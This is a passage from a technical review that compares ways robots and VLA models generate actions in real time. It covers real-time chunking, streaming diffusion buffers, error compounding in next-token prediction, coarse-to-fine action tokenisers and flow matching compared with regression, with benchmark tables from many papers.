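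With real-time chunking, success also always rose when the robot carried out fewer actions from each chunk before switching to the next. This supports the argument for the feedback loop, because the usual penalty for frequent switching disappeared once the joins between chunks were consistent.

The researchers then ran π0.5 on a two-armed robot at 50 actions per second. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They compared the normal delay of about six actions with delays of about 11 and 16, made by adding 100 and 200 milliseconds. They measured throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

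Real-time chunking lost no throughput as the delay grew, while the robot that paused between chunks got steadily slower. With either amount of added delay, temporal ensembling shook the arms enough to trigger the robot's safety stop. Real-time chunking also completed tasks sooner than the pausing robot even when the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests it made fewer mistakes. At the normal delay, though, its lead in throughput was not statistically significant.

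These results are stronger evidence of smoothness than of the ability to react to change. Matches, cables and shirts mostly stay where they are until the robot moves them, so an image 300 milliseconds old is still fairly accurate. If a cup moves just after the camera takes an image, a robot with a delay of 16 actions needs at least 16 actions to get the next image and another 16 for the computation. Its reaction therefore takes at least 640 milliseconds, however smooth the joins are. *FASTER: Rethinking Real-Time Flow VLAs* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named work on action tokens, argues more generally that real-time VLAs have mostly improved smoothness and neglected reaction.

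### Correcting each action as it happens

Real-time chunking also adds to the latency it is meant to hide, because its adjustments require extra computation at each denoising step. Black and colleagues measured an increase from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that π0.5 took 1.79 times as long with it, which raised the delay from three actions to six on the hardware tested.

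Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, avoid this overhead by simulating the delay during training, so the policy learns to continue from actions the robot has already committed to. In simulation, this successor worked better than the original method at longer delays. On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, it matched the original's speed and performance with less computation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a VLA that also receives the committed actions as part of its input and takes 80 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a consumer graphics card.

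*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares both versions with two other methods, VLASH and A2C2. VLASH gives the policy the robot's own predicted position at the start of the new chunk. A2C2 leaves the policy unchanged and adds a small network that uses the latest image to correct each action before the robot carries it out. The table shows approximate success rates on LIBERO with SmolVLA, a small VLA that carried out 50 actions from each chunk.

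| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Real-time chunking performed best at short delays and lost most of its advantage at long ones. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that both versions get much worse at high latency. VLASH's figures are probably too favourable, because the test gave it the robot's true future positions from recorded demonstrations.

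A2C2's result is the best evidence here that the loop matters. With a delay of 20 and chunks of 50, the average action is based on an image 44.5 actions old, but A2C2 adds a small network that corrects actions using the current image. Success was more than 45 points higher with the small network, although the large policy generated its chunks in the same way. For comparison, diffusion led autoregression by seven or eight points when Liu and colleagues trained both within HybridVLA.

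That comparison is only rough, because the tasks differed and a delay of 20 actions, or 400 milliseconds at 50 actions per second, is extreme. A2C2 also gained about nine points with no delay, so some of its benefit may come from extra training rather than newer images. It would be fairer to conclude only that the loop matters more than the generator when latency is high.

Other designs run the large network slowly and the action module often. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes an action module that computes a new chunk at every step, using the robot's current position and the latest output from a slower network that interprets the scene. AR-VLA divides the work similarly and also has a memory of past movements.

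### A separate noise level for each action

All of these methods still finish a whole chunk of actions before the robot executes any of them. The robot needs its next action first, and later ones can stay rough until it has observed more.

*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) trains a model on sequences in which each item has its own random noise level, so the model learns to handle any combination of levels. Noise acts as a partial mask. An item at level 0 is fully visible, and an item at level 1 is pure noise and completely hidden. For a sequence of four items, next-token prediction corresponds to levels such as 0, 0, 0 and 1, because the model sees three items and has to produce the fourth. Ordinary diffusion gives every item the same level, such as ½.

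The tested version also has a memory that it updates after each item. When the new item is noise-free, the update works like revising a belief after an observation. Pure noise provides no information, so the model can only predict. At run time, it can keep the near future clear and the distant future noisy, which makes sense because a little uncertainty about the next moment usually leads to much more about later ones.

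*Streaming Diffusion Policy* (Høeg, Du and Egeland, 2024) applies the same idea to a robot's actions. The system keeps a buffer of future actions and denoises each a little whenever a new observation arrives. Suppose the buffer holds four actions, A to D, with noise levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The table shows one cycle.

| Stage | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to move | A: 0 | B: 1/3 | C: 2/3 | D: 1 |
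| The robot carries out A and the rest shift | B: 1/3 | C: 2/3 | D: 1 | Empty |
| Using a new image, the network removes 1/3 of the noise from each | B: 0 | C: 1/3 | D: 2/3 | Empty |
| The system adds fresh noise at the end | B: 0 | C: 1/3 | D: 2/3 | E: 1 |

The buffer is now back in its starting state, shifted forward by one action, and the robot can carry out B. If denoising takes nine steps, ordinary diffusion has to run all nine before the robot can move. With the buffer, each action needs only three more, because earlier cycles have already done the other six.

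The network also refines each action using several different images, three by the time the robot carries out D. If the cup moves left, the next image can reshape D, which is still pure noise, but can only adjust B, which is nearly finished. The robot therefore carries out finished actions while later ones are still coarse.

This also discourages the robot from switching between routes. In the obstacle example, suppose B has a noise level of 1/3 and a current value of 0.4. The formula gives a 99% chance that B will end up on the right, provided the new image still leaves both routes open. The same tendency could make the robot slow to change course when it needs to, and Høeg and colleagues suggest a shorter buffer for tasks that require quick reactions.

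In simulation, Streaming Diffusion Policy did about as well as Diffusion Policy. On a real robot that had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, it succeeded in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 50% for Diffusion Policy and 40% for Consistency Policy, a diffusion policy trained to need very few steps. Consistency Policy was the fastest but least successful, taking 0.01 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.07 for Streaming Diffusion Policy and 0.13 for Diffusion Policy. Running the loop faster does not help much if each new plan undoes the last. Høeg and colleagues report that the other two policies tended to get stuck making tiny back-and-forth movements because they kept replanning from scratch.

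The experiment does not show how well the buffer works when objects move on their own. The block moved only when the robot pushed it, the arm stopped while the network computed, and the buffer held just two chunks.

The loop and the generator are not fully separate here either. Høeg and colleagues trained a policy with the same noise level for every action, as ordinary diffusion does, and then ran it with the buffer. It scored 0.29 on a simulated version of the task. Training with the best mixture of noise levels raised the score to 0.90. This kind of loop therefore needs a generator trained for it, although *RAVEL* (2026) shows that researchers can adapt existing flow-matching VLAs.

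### Taking the world model out of the loop

World models can also use uneven noise levels, but the best-known result concerns training. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy inside a diffusion world model, as Hafner and colleagues did with Dreamer 4. It denoises several imagined frames in parallel, keeping the nearer ones less noisy, instead of finishing each frame before starting the next.

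The policy then has to choose actions from frames that are still noisy, and its choices may change as the frames become clearer. Because the policy samples each action from its probabilities, an action could also change by chance, which would alter the frames that follow. Cohen and colleagues prevent these random changes by drawing the random numbers once and reusing them throughout denoising. For example, if the policy goes left whenever the number is below the probability of left, a draw of 0.3 gives left when that probability is 50% and still gives left when it rises to 60%.

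They tested the method on four Atari games and four tasks in Craftium, a set of 3D environments. The usual frame-by-frame method took 32 denoising steps to generate 32 frames, while the parallel method took 16. The policies performed about as well in all eight environments. Training on Atari took 19 hours instead of 27. When they went back to fresh random draws, performance dropped substantially.

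This saves time in training but does not make the deployed policy faster, because that policy is a small network that runs without the world model and generates no video. A robot can therefore benefit from a slow generator without its feedback loop waiting for it.

Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026) do something similar for robot arms in *W2A*, training an action model to match the internal features of a video generator and then discarding the generator. The action model runs about 21 times as fast as a typical world action model and succeeds in 95.9% of trials on LIBERO, compared with 88.7% for a smaller version of DreamZero. At run time, W2A adds some noise to the unused actions from the previous chunk and refines them with the new image instead of starting again from pure noise. Quick reactions don't raise scores on LIBERO, however, so these results don't show whether the extra speed helps.

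### Language models that reason while the world moves

If the feedback loop matters this much, it should also help a model that generates one token after another. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter language model that played Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. The model reasons in words before each move, but the game advances after a fixed number of tokens whether or not the model has decided, so fewer tokens between updates give it less time to think.

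The researchers changed training in three ways. The model practised in games that kept running while it reasoned. New observations entered its text as soon as they appeared, even in the middle of its reasoning. The games started slowly and gradually sped up. The table shows how often different versions of the model won a Frogger task in which the frog has to cross the road and come back. None of them had been trained on this task.

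| Training | 400 tokens per update | 50 tokens per update |
|---|---|---|
| Games that wait for the model | 49.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning cut off before each update | 97.2% | 24.2% |
| All three changes | 94.6% | 69.3% |

At 50 tokens per update, the model trained on games that wait for each move lost every time because it was still reasoning when a car hit the frog. The model with the cut-off always moved in time, but often into a car. The third model did better because it had learned when to stop reasoning. A version that never reasoned also did worse than the full method, so reacting quickly was not enough.

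New observations accounted for only part of the improvement, and the model also needed training to make good use of a faster loop. In Snake, with 200 tokens per update, practising in a running game raised the average reward on familiar tasks from 0.16 to 0.56, and adding observations during reasoning raised it to 0.94. With 50 tokens per update, adding observations raised the reward only from 0.55 to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the game then raised it to 0.85.

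*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced an earlier approach, AgileThinker, which uses one process for quick reactions and another for longer planning, and does better than either alone when time is short. But in tests by Schneider and colleagues, it earned only 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, averaged over all speeds. They attribute this to the model they built it from, which was trained on games that pause until the model acts.

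These experiments show that next-token prediction can work in a changing world, at least in simple games with a few possible moves. They measure time in tokens instead of seconds, and they don't use a robot arm. The training method also depends on slowing the game down at first, which nobody can do with the physical world.

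## Whether left-to-right generation itself limits action

The model that learned to play Frogger in real time still generated one token at a time. Critics of next-token prediction think generating this way causes problems that practice and fresh observations cannot remove. They argue that small errors accumulate, that training on correct sequences teaches a model to continue a plan but not to choose one, that a token can't be taken back, and that running the network once per token is too slow. If they are right, that would support the second premise of the argument against next-token prediction, that such a model offers no usable coarse estimate before it finishes.

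### Errors that accumulate

LeCun has put the first complaint into a formula, which PPC Land, in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, reproduces from his slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, an output of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all tokens in a 100-token sequence are correct is 37%, an example that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also uses. For the 350 tokens that binning needs for one second of arm movement, the chance is 3%.

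The result depends heavily on how engineers turn movements into tokens. FAST would need about 30 tokens for the same second, which raises the probability to 74%. But each FAST token describes more of the movement, so a model may get a larger share of them wrong, and each mistake may distort the movement more.

LeCun's slide assumes that errors are independent, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in an interview. It isn't the weakest part of the argument, because the probability of a fully correct output can fall exponentially even if errors are dependent. By the chain rule, the probability of n correct tokens is the product of the terms (1 − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the chance of an error at token i when all the earlier tokens are right. If eᵢ never falls below 1%, the product can't exceed 0.99ⁿ.

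The argument depends on the assumption that one wrong token ruins the whole output. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are unrecoverable in systems that use a verifier to guide generation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the assumption explicit in a formal version of the argument by requiring that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so a later token never undoes an earlier mistake.

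A model that generates movements left to right can often correct an earlier error with a later action. Suppose an arm should move 1 centimetre in each of two steps but moves 1.2 in the first. A model that conditions on its own first action can output 0.8 for the second, and the arm ends up in the right place. Models that predict both actions independently can't make this correction. Later actions can't undo some other mistakes, such as knocking a cup off the table.

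*Beyond Exponential Decay* offers a different reply, which separates k key tokens from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 10 of 350 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have an error rate of 0.01%, the probability of success is 87%. But this improvement comes entirely from assuming that the other 340 tokens are almost always right. If the average error rate stayed at 1% and all the errors fell on the ten key tokens, each of those would fail 35% of the time and the probability of success would be 1.3%, which is lower than LeCun's figure.

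### How feedback changes the bound

Robotics has an older theory of accumulating errors, and tokens play no part in it. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed behaviour cloning in 2010. Suppose a robot makes T decisions in a task, and its policy makes a mistake with probability ε in situations like those in the demonstrations. One mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstrator ever reached, where it may do everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step t can therefore spoil T − t + 1 steps, and adding up the possibilities gives

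expected spoiled steps ≤ ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≤ T²ε

The damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed how to do better. Their method lets the policy act, asks an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. If an expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u steps, the bound falls to roughly

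uTε

plus a term that does not grow with T. For a task with 100 decisions and a mistake rate of one in 1,000, the first bound allows 10 spoiled steps. If recovery costs five steps, the second allows about half a step.

Neither bound depends on how the policy produces an action. T counts decisions, so a diffusion policy that learns by behaviour cloning has the same quadratic bound as a token policy. Predicting actions in chunks reduces the number of decisions but delays corrections. To recover from its mistakes, a policy needs new observations and must also have learned what to do in the situations those mistakes lead to.

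### Training on correct prefixes

During ordinary next-token training, a model receives the correct earlier tokens at every position, a practice called teacher forcing. At run time it receives its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. This mismatch, called exposure bias, is the sequence-model counterpart of the problem Ross and Bagnell studied.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, describe a worse problem, in which the model never learns the right answer. Their path-finding task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length that meet at a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the centre and the end point of one arm. It has to write out the path from the centre to that end point.

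Only the first step requires a choice, because once the path has entered an arm, each point has just one connection leading onward. In training, the model receives the correct first step, so it can produce the remaining steps by looking up one connection at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the cheat leaves too little training signal for the one token that needs planning. At run time the model has to guess an arm, so with five arms it is right about one time in five.

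One fix is "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier answer tokens in the input with placeholders so that the model can't copy from them. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this didn't work consistently, although its successes support the view that teacher forcing is to blame. Another fix keeps teacher forcing and only reverses the order, so that the model writes the path from the end point to the centre. Each step is then a simple look-up, because only one connection leads inward from each point.

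Robot policies can learn similar shortcuts. This probably happened when Pertsch and colleagues sampled a curve too finely and their networks learned to repeat the previous value. It probably also happened with AR-VLA, which failed every simulated trial until its developers hid part of its history during training. Diffusion is less prone to this shortcut because high noise hides nearly all of the recorded movement, so the network has to work out the movement from the camera images. A diffusion policy still learns only from situations that demonstrators reached.

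### Tokens that cannot be taken back

In the obstacle example, a token model that has chosen "left" has to continue left, while a diffusion model can revise the whole movement until denoising ends. Committing early would not harm a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly, because it would choose "left" exactly as often as good movements go left. It does harm when the model picks its first token without accounting for the movements that can follow.

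Language models can plan part of their output before generating it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The model represented candidate rhyme words, such as "rabbit", before it started writing the second line. Suppressing that representation made the model write a line with a different ending. This shows that a model can choose how a line will end before writing its first word, but it doesn't show that VLAs plan movements in this way.

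Early commitment also occurs in diffusion models. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. CausalForcing, a streaming model, denoises one part of the video at a time and can't change a part once it is finished. The second model is bidirectional and denoises the whole video together, and the third, HDR, is the paper's own. All three start from the same video generator and are trained on the same 18,000 videos.

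| | Streaming diffusion | Bidirectional diffusion | HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 12% | 90% | 78% |
| Sokoban | 40% | 90% | 78% |
| One-line drawing | 48% | 82% | 70% |
| Sliding puzzle | 22% | 32% | 33% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 45% | 45% | 59% |
| Water pouring | 38% | 22% | 43% |
| Average success | 34% | 60% | 60% |
| Time per generation step | 0.72 s | 37.92 s | 0.70 s |

The streaming model did worst in mazes, where an early wrong turn ruins the rest of the route. But the ability to revise the whole video didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi, and the streaming model was better at water pouring, so committing early can't explain every difference.

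HDR recovers the lost performance without revising finished frames. It represents the video at six levels of detail and generates the coarsest level first. That level gets only five denoising steps, compared with 50 for the finest, so it stays noisy and several plans remain possible until later levels are generated. HDR still generates items in a fixed order, each conditioned on earlier ones, but it generates the general plan before the opening frames.

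There is less evidence from robots. Qian and colleagues also built a world action model with this design, and it succeeded in 3.0% of trials on RoboDojo, a simulated robot benchmark. The best rival without robot pretraining succeeded in 2.4%. Both rates are too low to show much about control.

Executing an action also commits the robot, because no generator can take it back once the arm has carried it out. A robot that replans can still discard the actions waiting in the chunk, whichever method generated them, unless it deliberately keeps some, as real-time chunking does.

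### One run of the network per token

The last complaint about left-to-right generation is that it takes too long. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *OAT*, measured the effect of token count by comparing several action formats on the same kind of small network. Each chunk contained 32 actions, and the robot carried out 16 before replanning. The table gives latency and success on LIBERO's long tasks, and successes out of 20 trials on each of two tasks with a real arm. Their own format, OAT, uses eight tokens per chunk, and the last four rows show the results when the policy generated only some of them.

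| Action format | Tokens | Latency | LIBERO | Ball into cup | Stacking cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 224 | 517 ms | 14% | 4 | 8 |
| FAST | 44 on average | 114 ms | 23% | 8 | 6 |
| Diffusion | None | 42 ms | 37% | 14 | 11 |
| OAT, first token | 1 | 11 ms | 12% | 7 | 3 |
| OAT, first two | 2 | 13 ms | 40% | 11 | 9 |
| OAT, first four | 4 | 17 ms | 46% | 13 | 12 |
| OAT, all eight | 8 | 27 ms | 56% | 16 | 16 |

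Each token takes roughly 2.5 milliseconds, so with only eight tokens the autoregressive policy is faster than diffusion. OAT's developers made these comparisons, which are probably unfair to FAST because the policy sometimes generated FAST sequences that didn't decode into a movement, and the test rejected them. With 20 trials per task, the lead of 16 to 14 over diffusion in the ball task could also be due to chance.

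A policy can also generate several tokens in one run, which reduces the number of runs but can lower its success rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up, *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*. They generated 16 tokens in blocks of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, which takes five runs instead of 16. Average success stayed at about 64% with one pretrained network, PaliGemma2, but fell from 57% to 51% with another, Qwen3VL.

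### Coarse movements made of tokens

OAT is also the clearest example of next-token prediction producing a coarse estimate of a whole action chunk. A policy that stops after two OAT tokens has a rough version of all 32 actions, whereas the first two tokens of a binned chunk describe only part of the first action.

Liu, Han and colleagues get this property from how they train the tokeniser. An encoder compresses a recorded chunk into eight tokens. The training procedure then picks a number K at random, hides every token after the first K, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the whole chunk from the tokens that remain. The first token is always visible and the eighth only when K is eight, so the encoder learns to put the most important information first. At run time, the policy can stop after any token and fill the remaining places with blanks.

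To test the effect of token order, the researchers trained another version without hiding any tokens. It had the same architecture and number of tokens, but success on LIBERO fell from 56% to 35%. Left-to-right generation worked much better when the tokens ran from coarse to fine.

FAST also lists coarse information first, but its format requires a complete set of coefficients for decoding, so a half-finished sequence usually can't be decoded. In OAT, every sequence decodes into a movement.

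Early commitment may even help here. The decoder learns to minimise squared error, so from one token it produces roughly the average of the recorded movements that share that token. With 1,000 possible tokens, the encoder can reduce its error most by giving different tokens to very different movements, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. The coarse movement would then average only leftward routes or only rightward ones, while an early diffusion estimate averages the two together. However, the first token is not guaranteed to separate them.

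*CARP*, by Gong, Ding and colleagues, builds the coarse-to-fine order out of four scales. Its tokeniser describes the whole chunk with one token, then uses two more for what that token missed, and then three and four more for what is still missing. A transformer similar to GPT-2 predicts one scale at a time, conditioned on all the coarser ones, and produces the tokens within a scale together, so a chunk takes four steps. The table gives average success in simulation, with the time needed to produce 400 actions in brackets.

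| Test | CARP | Diffusion policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut, exact object positions given | 98% (3.1 s) | 88–94% (35–38 s) |
| Fitting a square nut, from camera images | 88% (4.8 s) | 86–92% (45–47 s) |
| Eight tasks with one policy, from camera images | 85% (6.9 s) | 68–78% (107–112 s) |

The diffusion policies in the first two rows used 100 denoising steps. Chi and colleagues needed only ten on real robots, and ten steps would probably cut the time in the first row to about 3.5 seconds, close to CARP's. The tenfold speed advantage that Gong and colleagues report therefore depends mostly on their running the diffusion policies with 100 steps.

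The CARP paper also compares CARP with Behavior Transformer, which it describes as autoregressive and which fitted the nut in only 54% of trials. But the paper defines that policy so that each action depends on the observed states and not on the other actions in the chunk. The policy therefore doesn't follow the chain rule, and its poor result isn't evidence against left-to-right generation. CARP does show that an autoregressive model can match diffusion when it starts with the whole movement.

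*Coarse-to-Control* (2026) keeps ordinary next-token prediction but has the model generate a plan before the actions. The plan divides up to 160 future actions into stretches and records only the total movement in each stretch and whether the gripper ends up open or closed. The model then generates the next few actions, using the same token vocabulary as for the plan.

On LIBERO, the success rate was 96.5% without a plan, 97.6% with a plan covering 40 actions and 97.9% with one covering 160. The paper claims the largest gains on long tasks, but in this comparison the success rate on LIBERO's long tasks rose only from 94.2% to 95.0%, or four more successes in 500 trials. On four real-world tasks, the policy averaged 62.5% success and did better than π0 on all but the simplest.

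The robot never carries out the plan, and it can't move until the tokens that follow the plan are ready. Generating a plan first therefore addresses early commitment but slightly increases latency. CARP also decodes all four scales before the robot moves. Of the three designs, only OAT lets the robot act on an unfinished sequence.

### Stopping before the computation is complete

Early exit lets a network answer before it has run all the computation available to it. For example, *Latent Memory Palace* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes RD-VLA, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and stops when its predicted actions barely change from one pass to the next.

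Zhu and colleagues' own policy generates internal tokens one at a time, and a decoder then turns them into a chunk of actions. The tokens don't stand for words or particular movements. The policy learns when to stop and can end the series at any point by producing a stop token. Each extra token makes the training objective stricter about precision, so another token is worthwhile only if it helps predict the action more exactly.

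The policy learned to use fewer tokens, and so to act faster, when the demonstrators' actions varied more. It used the fewest when the gripper was about to open or close, because people do this at slightly different times and more computation can't predict the exact moment.

In 20 trials per task on a real robot, the policy put a peg in a hole 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a diffusion policy of the same size. It cleared a whole table in 55% of trials, compared with 25% for the diffusion policy. On 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, the gap was much smaller, at 93.3% to 90.9%.

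Zhu and colleagues also cut the series short in a simulated task where a robot steers around obstacles. With fewer tokens, the policy settled on one good route instead of varying its route, and it didn't average several routes into a collision. They suspect that this comes from training by reinforcement learning. The result shows that a shortened autoregressive computation can still produce a usable movement.

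These policies can act before they finish reasoning, but not before they finish processing the image, since Zhu and colleagues' network encodes the camera images in full before it produces its first token. A policy that has learned to stop when more computation won't help has not necessarily learned to stop because the cup is about to move out of reach, so it may still act too late.

The second premise of the argument against next-token prediction is therefore not true in general. It is true of policies that list their actions in order of time, and a different token order removes the problem. Errors that grow over a whole task come from missing feedback and from demonstrations that never show how to recover, so they affect diffusion policies too. The Clever Hans cheat does come from next-token training, but it appears only when the token order puts the hardest choice first and makes the rest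 easy to copy. The closest thing to an inherent limit of next-token prediction is the time it takes to compute tokens one after another, and at eight tokens per chunk this took less time than diffusion.

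## Whether a half-refined prediction is enough to act on

The argument against next-token prediction also depends on its third premise, that a refinement model has a usable estimate before it finishes. This can fail, as in the obstacle example, where an early estimate may average two good movements into a bad one. How often that happens depends on what the later denoising steps add and on whether the model is refining an action, a predicted future or a percept. For actions and futures, researchers have tested this by removing steps and measuring how much worse the robot performs.

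### Flow matching against plain regression

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks in two ways to compare policies that refine their actions with policies that don't. The flow-matching version took nine steps to produce a chunk of actions. The regression version learned to minimise the squared difference from the recorded chunk, and produced its chunk in a single pass. To keep the networks identical, the researchers gave the regression version zeros in place of the noisy chunk. The comparison covered 28 benchmarks and included the pretrained π0, which they adapted to LIBERO with both methods.

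The flow matching and regression versions did about equally well on most tasks, whether the input was camera images or exact object positions. Flow matching led by more than 5% on only a few tasks, and these required high precision, such as inserting one part into another. Network design affected success more than the choice between the two methods. Pan and colleagues therefore suspect that diffusion looked better in earlier comparisons partly because the rival policies used weaker networks.

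With perfect training, one big step from noise gives the average of the recorded actions, which is what regression learns. Pan and colleagues also trained a flow policy limited to that single step, and it matched regression. So a one-step estimate is good enough to act on in most of these tasks. This is indirect evidence about stopping early, because they trained the policy to finish in one step, and a policy trained to take nine steps might have a worse first estimate.

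### Why averaging did so little harm

Regression should fail wherever demonstrators chose between distinct options, and Chi and colleagues gave this as one reason for diffusion's success. Pan and colleagues looked for distinct options in three situations where they seemed most likely. In the first, the arm could go around a T-shaped block on either side. In the second, a kitchen robot could start with any of several subtasks. In the third, demonstrators had paused for different lengths of time just before contact in Tool-Hang, a simulated task with a precise insertion.

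The researchers sampled many actions from the flow policy in each situation, and the samples always formed a single cluster. With the T-shaped block, all the sampled paths went to the same side, although Chi and colleagues had seen their own policy go to each side about equally often. The researchers then had the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled action chunks. If some samples had gone left and others right, the average would have run into the block.

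| Task | Random starting noise | Starting noise set to zero | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Averaging lowered performance by at most four points. Pan and colleagues attribute this small drop to a shortage of data. Each observation consists of many numbers and there are few demonstrations, so the data rarely contain two different actions for nearly the same observation. A network can learn to go left for one block position and right for a slightly different one, without having to represent both options at once. This could change with much larger datasets, and Pan and colleagues leave open how common distinct options are when one policy learns many tasks.

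A policy that switches sides like this has to respond sharply to small differences in the observation, and perhaps repeated steps make that easier. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this. If the good actions for each observation form a single cluster, then even with infinitely many steps

sensitivity of the finished action ≤ L · √(1 + 1/κ)

where sensitivity means how fast the action changes with the observation, L is the greatest sensitivity of the velocity that the network predicts at any step, and κ measures how tightly the actions cluster. For a normal distribution, κ is one divided by the variance. With a variance of 0.25, κ is 4 and the finished action can be at most 12% more sensitive than a single step. When the researchers measured sensitivity on three tasks, the regression policies turned out to be the more sensitive ones.

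### Two passes on tasks that need precision

Refinement helped on the tasks that required precision. On Tool-Hang, flow matching succeeded in 78% of trials and regression in 58%, averaged over three network designs. To check whether hidden variation among the human demonstrators caused this gap, Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a trained flow policy that always started from zero noise, so it did the same thing whenever it was in the same situation. After training on these demonstrations, flow matching still had the higher success rate, at 72% compared with 64% for regression.

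They conclude that variation in the demonstrations can't fully explain the advantage, which is right. But the gap fell from 20 points to 8, so variation may explain more than half of it on this task. (The new demonstrations may also have differed from the human ones in other ways.)

To find out what explains the rest, they built policies that keep only some of the ingredients of flow matching. The most successful one, which they call the minimal iterative policy, makes two passes:

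first estimate = π(o, 0, 0)

final action = π(o, 0.9 × first estimate, 0.9)

Here π is the network and o is the observation. The second input is the unfinished action, and the third is how far refinement has progressed. In training, the network learns to predict the recorded action a from the observation alone on the first pass, and from the mixture 0.9·a + 0.1·z on the second, where z is random noise. The table compares this policy with related ones.

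| Policy | Passes | Noise in training | Success on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | No | Below flow matching |
| Single-step flow | 1 | Yes | About the same as regression |
| Two-step regression | 2 | No | Worse than regression |
| Minimal iterative policy | 2 | Yes | About the same as flow matching |
| Flow matching | 9 | Yes | Best, or level with the minimal policy |

Neither a second pass nor noise helped without the other. Without noise, the second pass is trained on exactly 0.9·a, so the network only has to divide by 0.9 and never learns to correct a first estimate that is slightly wrong. Teacher forcing allows similar shortcuts. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that noise prepares the second pass for the imperfect inputs it will receive at run time.

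The minimal policy also performed about as well as flow matching when they adapted π0 to LIBERO. It succeeded in an average of 92.7% of trials across four groups of tasks, compared with 92.5% for flow matching and 90.6% for regression.

The obstacle example suggests that a second pass can turn a slight lean into a definite choice. If 52.5% of the demonstrators go around the right side, the first pass outputs the average, 0.05, which would send the robot into the obstacle. Given 0.9 × 0.05 as input, a perfectly trained second pass outputs more than 0.99. If the demonstrators split exactly evenly, both passes output 0 and the robot crashes. The minimal policy can therefore match flow matching only where exact ties are rare, as they seem to be on these benchmarks.

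Pan and colleagues call the benefit "manifold adherence". All the policies predicted recorded actions about equally well, but in situations slightly off the demonstrated path, those that combined noise with repeated passes produced actions closer to what experts did in neighbouring situations. In one illustration with the T-shaped block, paths sampled with few steps ran into the block, while paths sampled with more steps went around it. Nobody yet knows why refinement has this effect. The researchers found no simple mathematical explanation, and they point out that regression should also learn to stay close to expert actions.

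For actions, the third premise holds on most of the benchmarks, but this is because the tasks are easy enough for a single pass to be sufficient. Where precision matters, acting on the first estimate lowers scores by up to 20 points, and one more pass recovers most of the loss. These results don't support using a long series of refinement steps and moving the arm partway through.

### Acting on an unfinished video

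The robot carries out the actions but never the predicted future, so the prediction only has to contain enough information for another part of the network to compute those actions.

*mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) builds a policy around Cosmos-Predict2, a 2-billion-parameter video generator. The generator takes five recent camera frames and the instruction, and starts to denoise a video of what should happen next. A smaller module takes features from one of the generator's middle layers and produces the actions by flow matching. During training, the researchers add a random amount of noise to the recorded future video, so the action module learns to work with features from any stage of denoising. At run time, they can therefore stop denoising at any point.

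They first tested how much the robot's success depends on the video. When the action module received features from a recording of the true future, it succeeded in nearly every trial, even with a video generator that had not been adapted to robot videos. Working out the actions is easy once the future is known, so one might expect a finished video to work better than an unfinished one.

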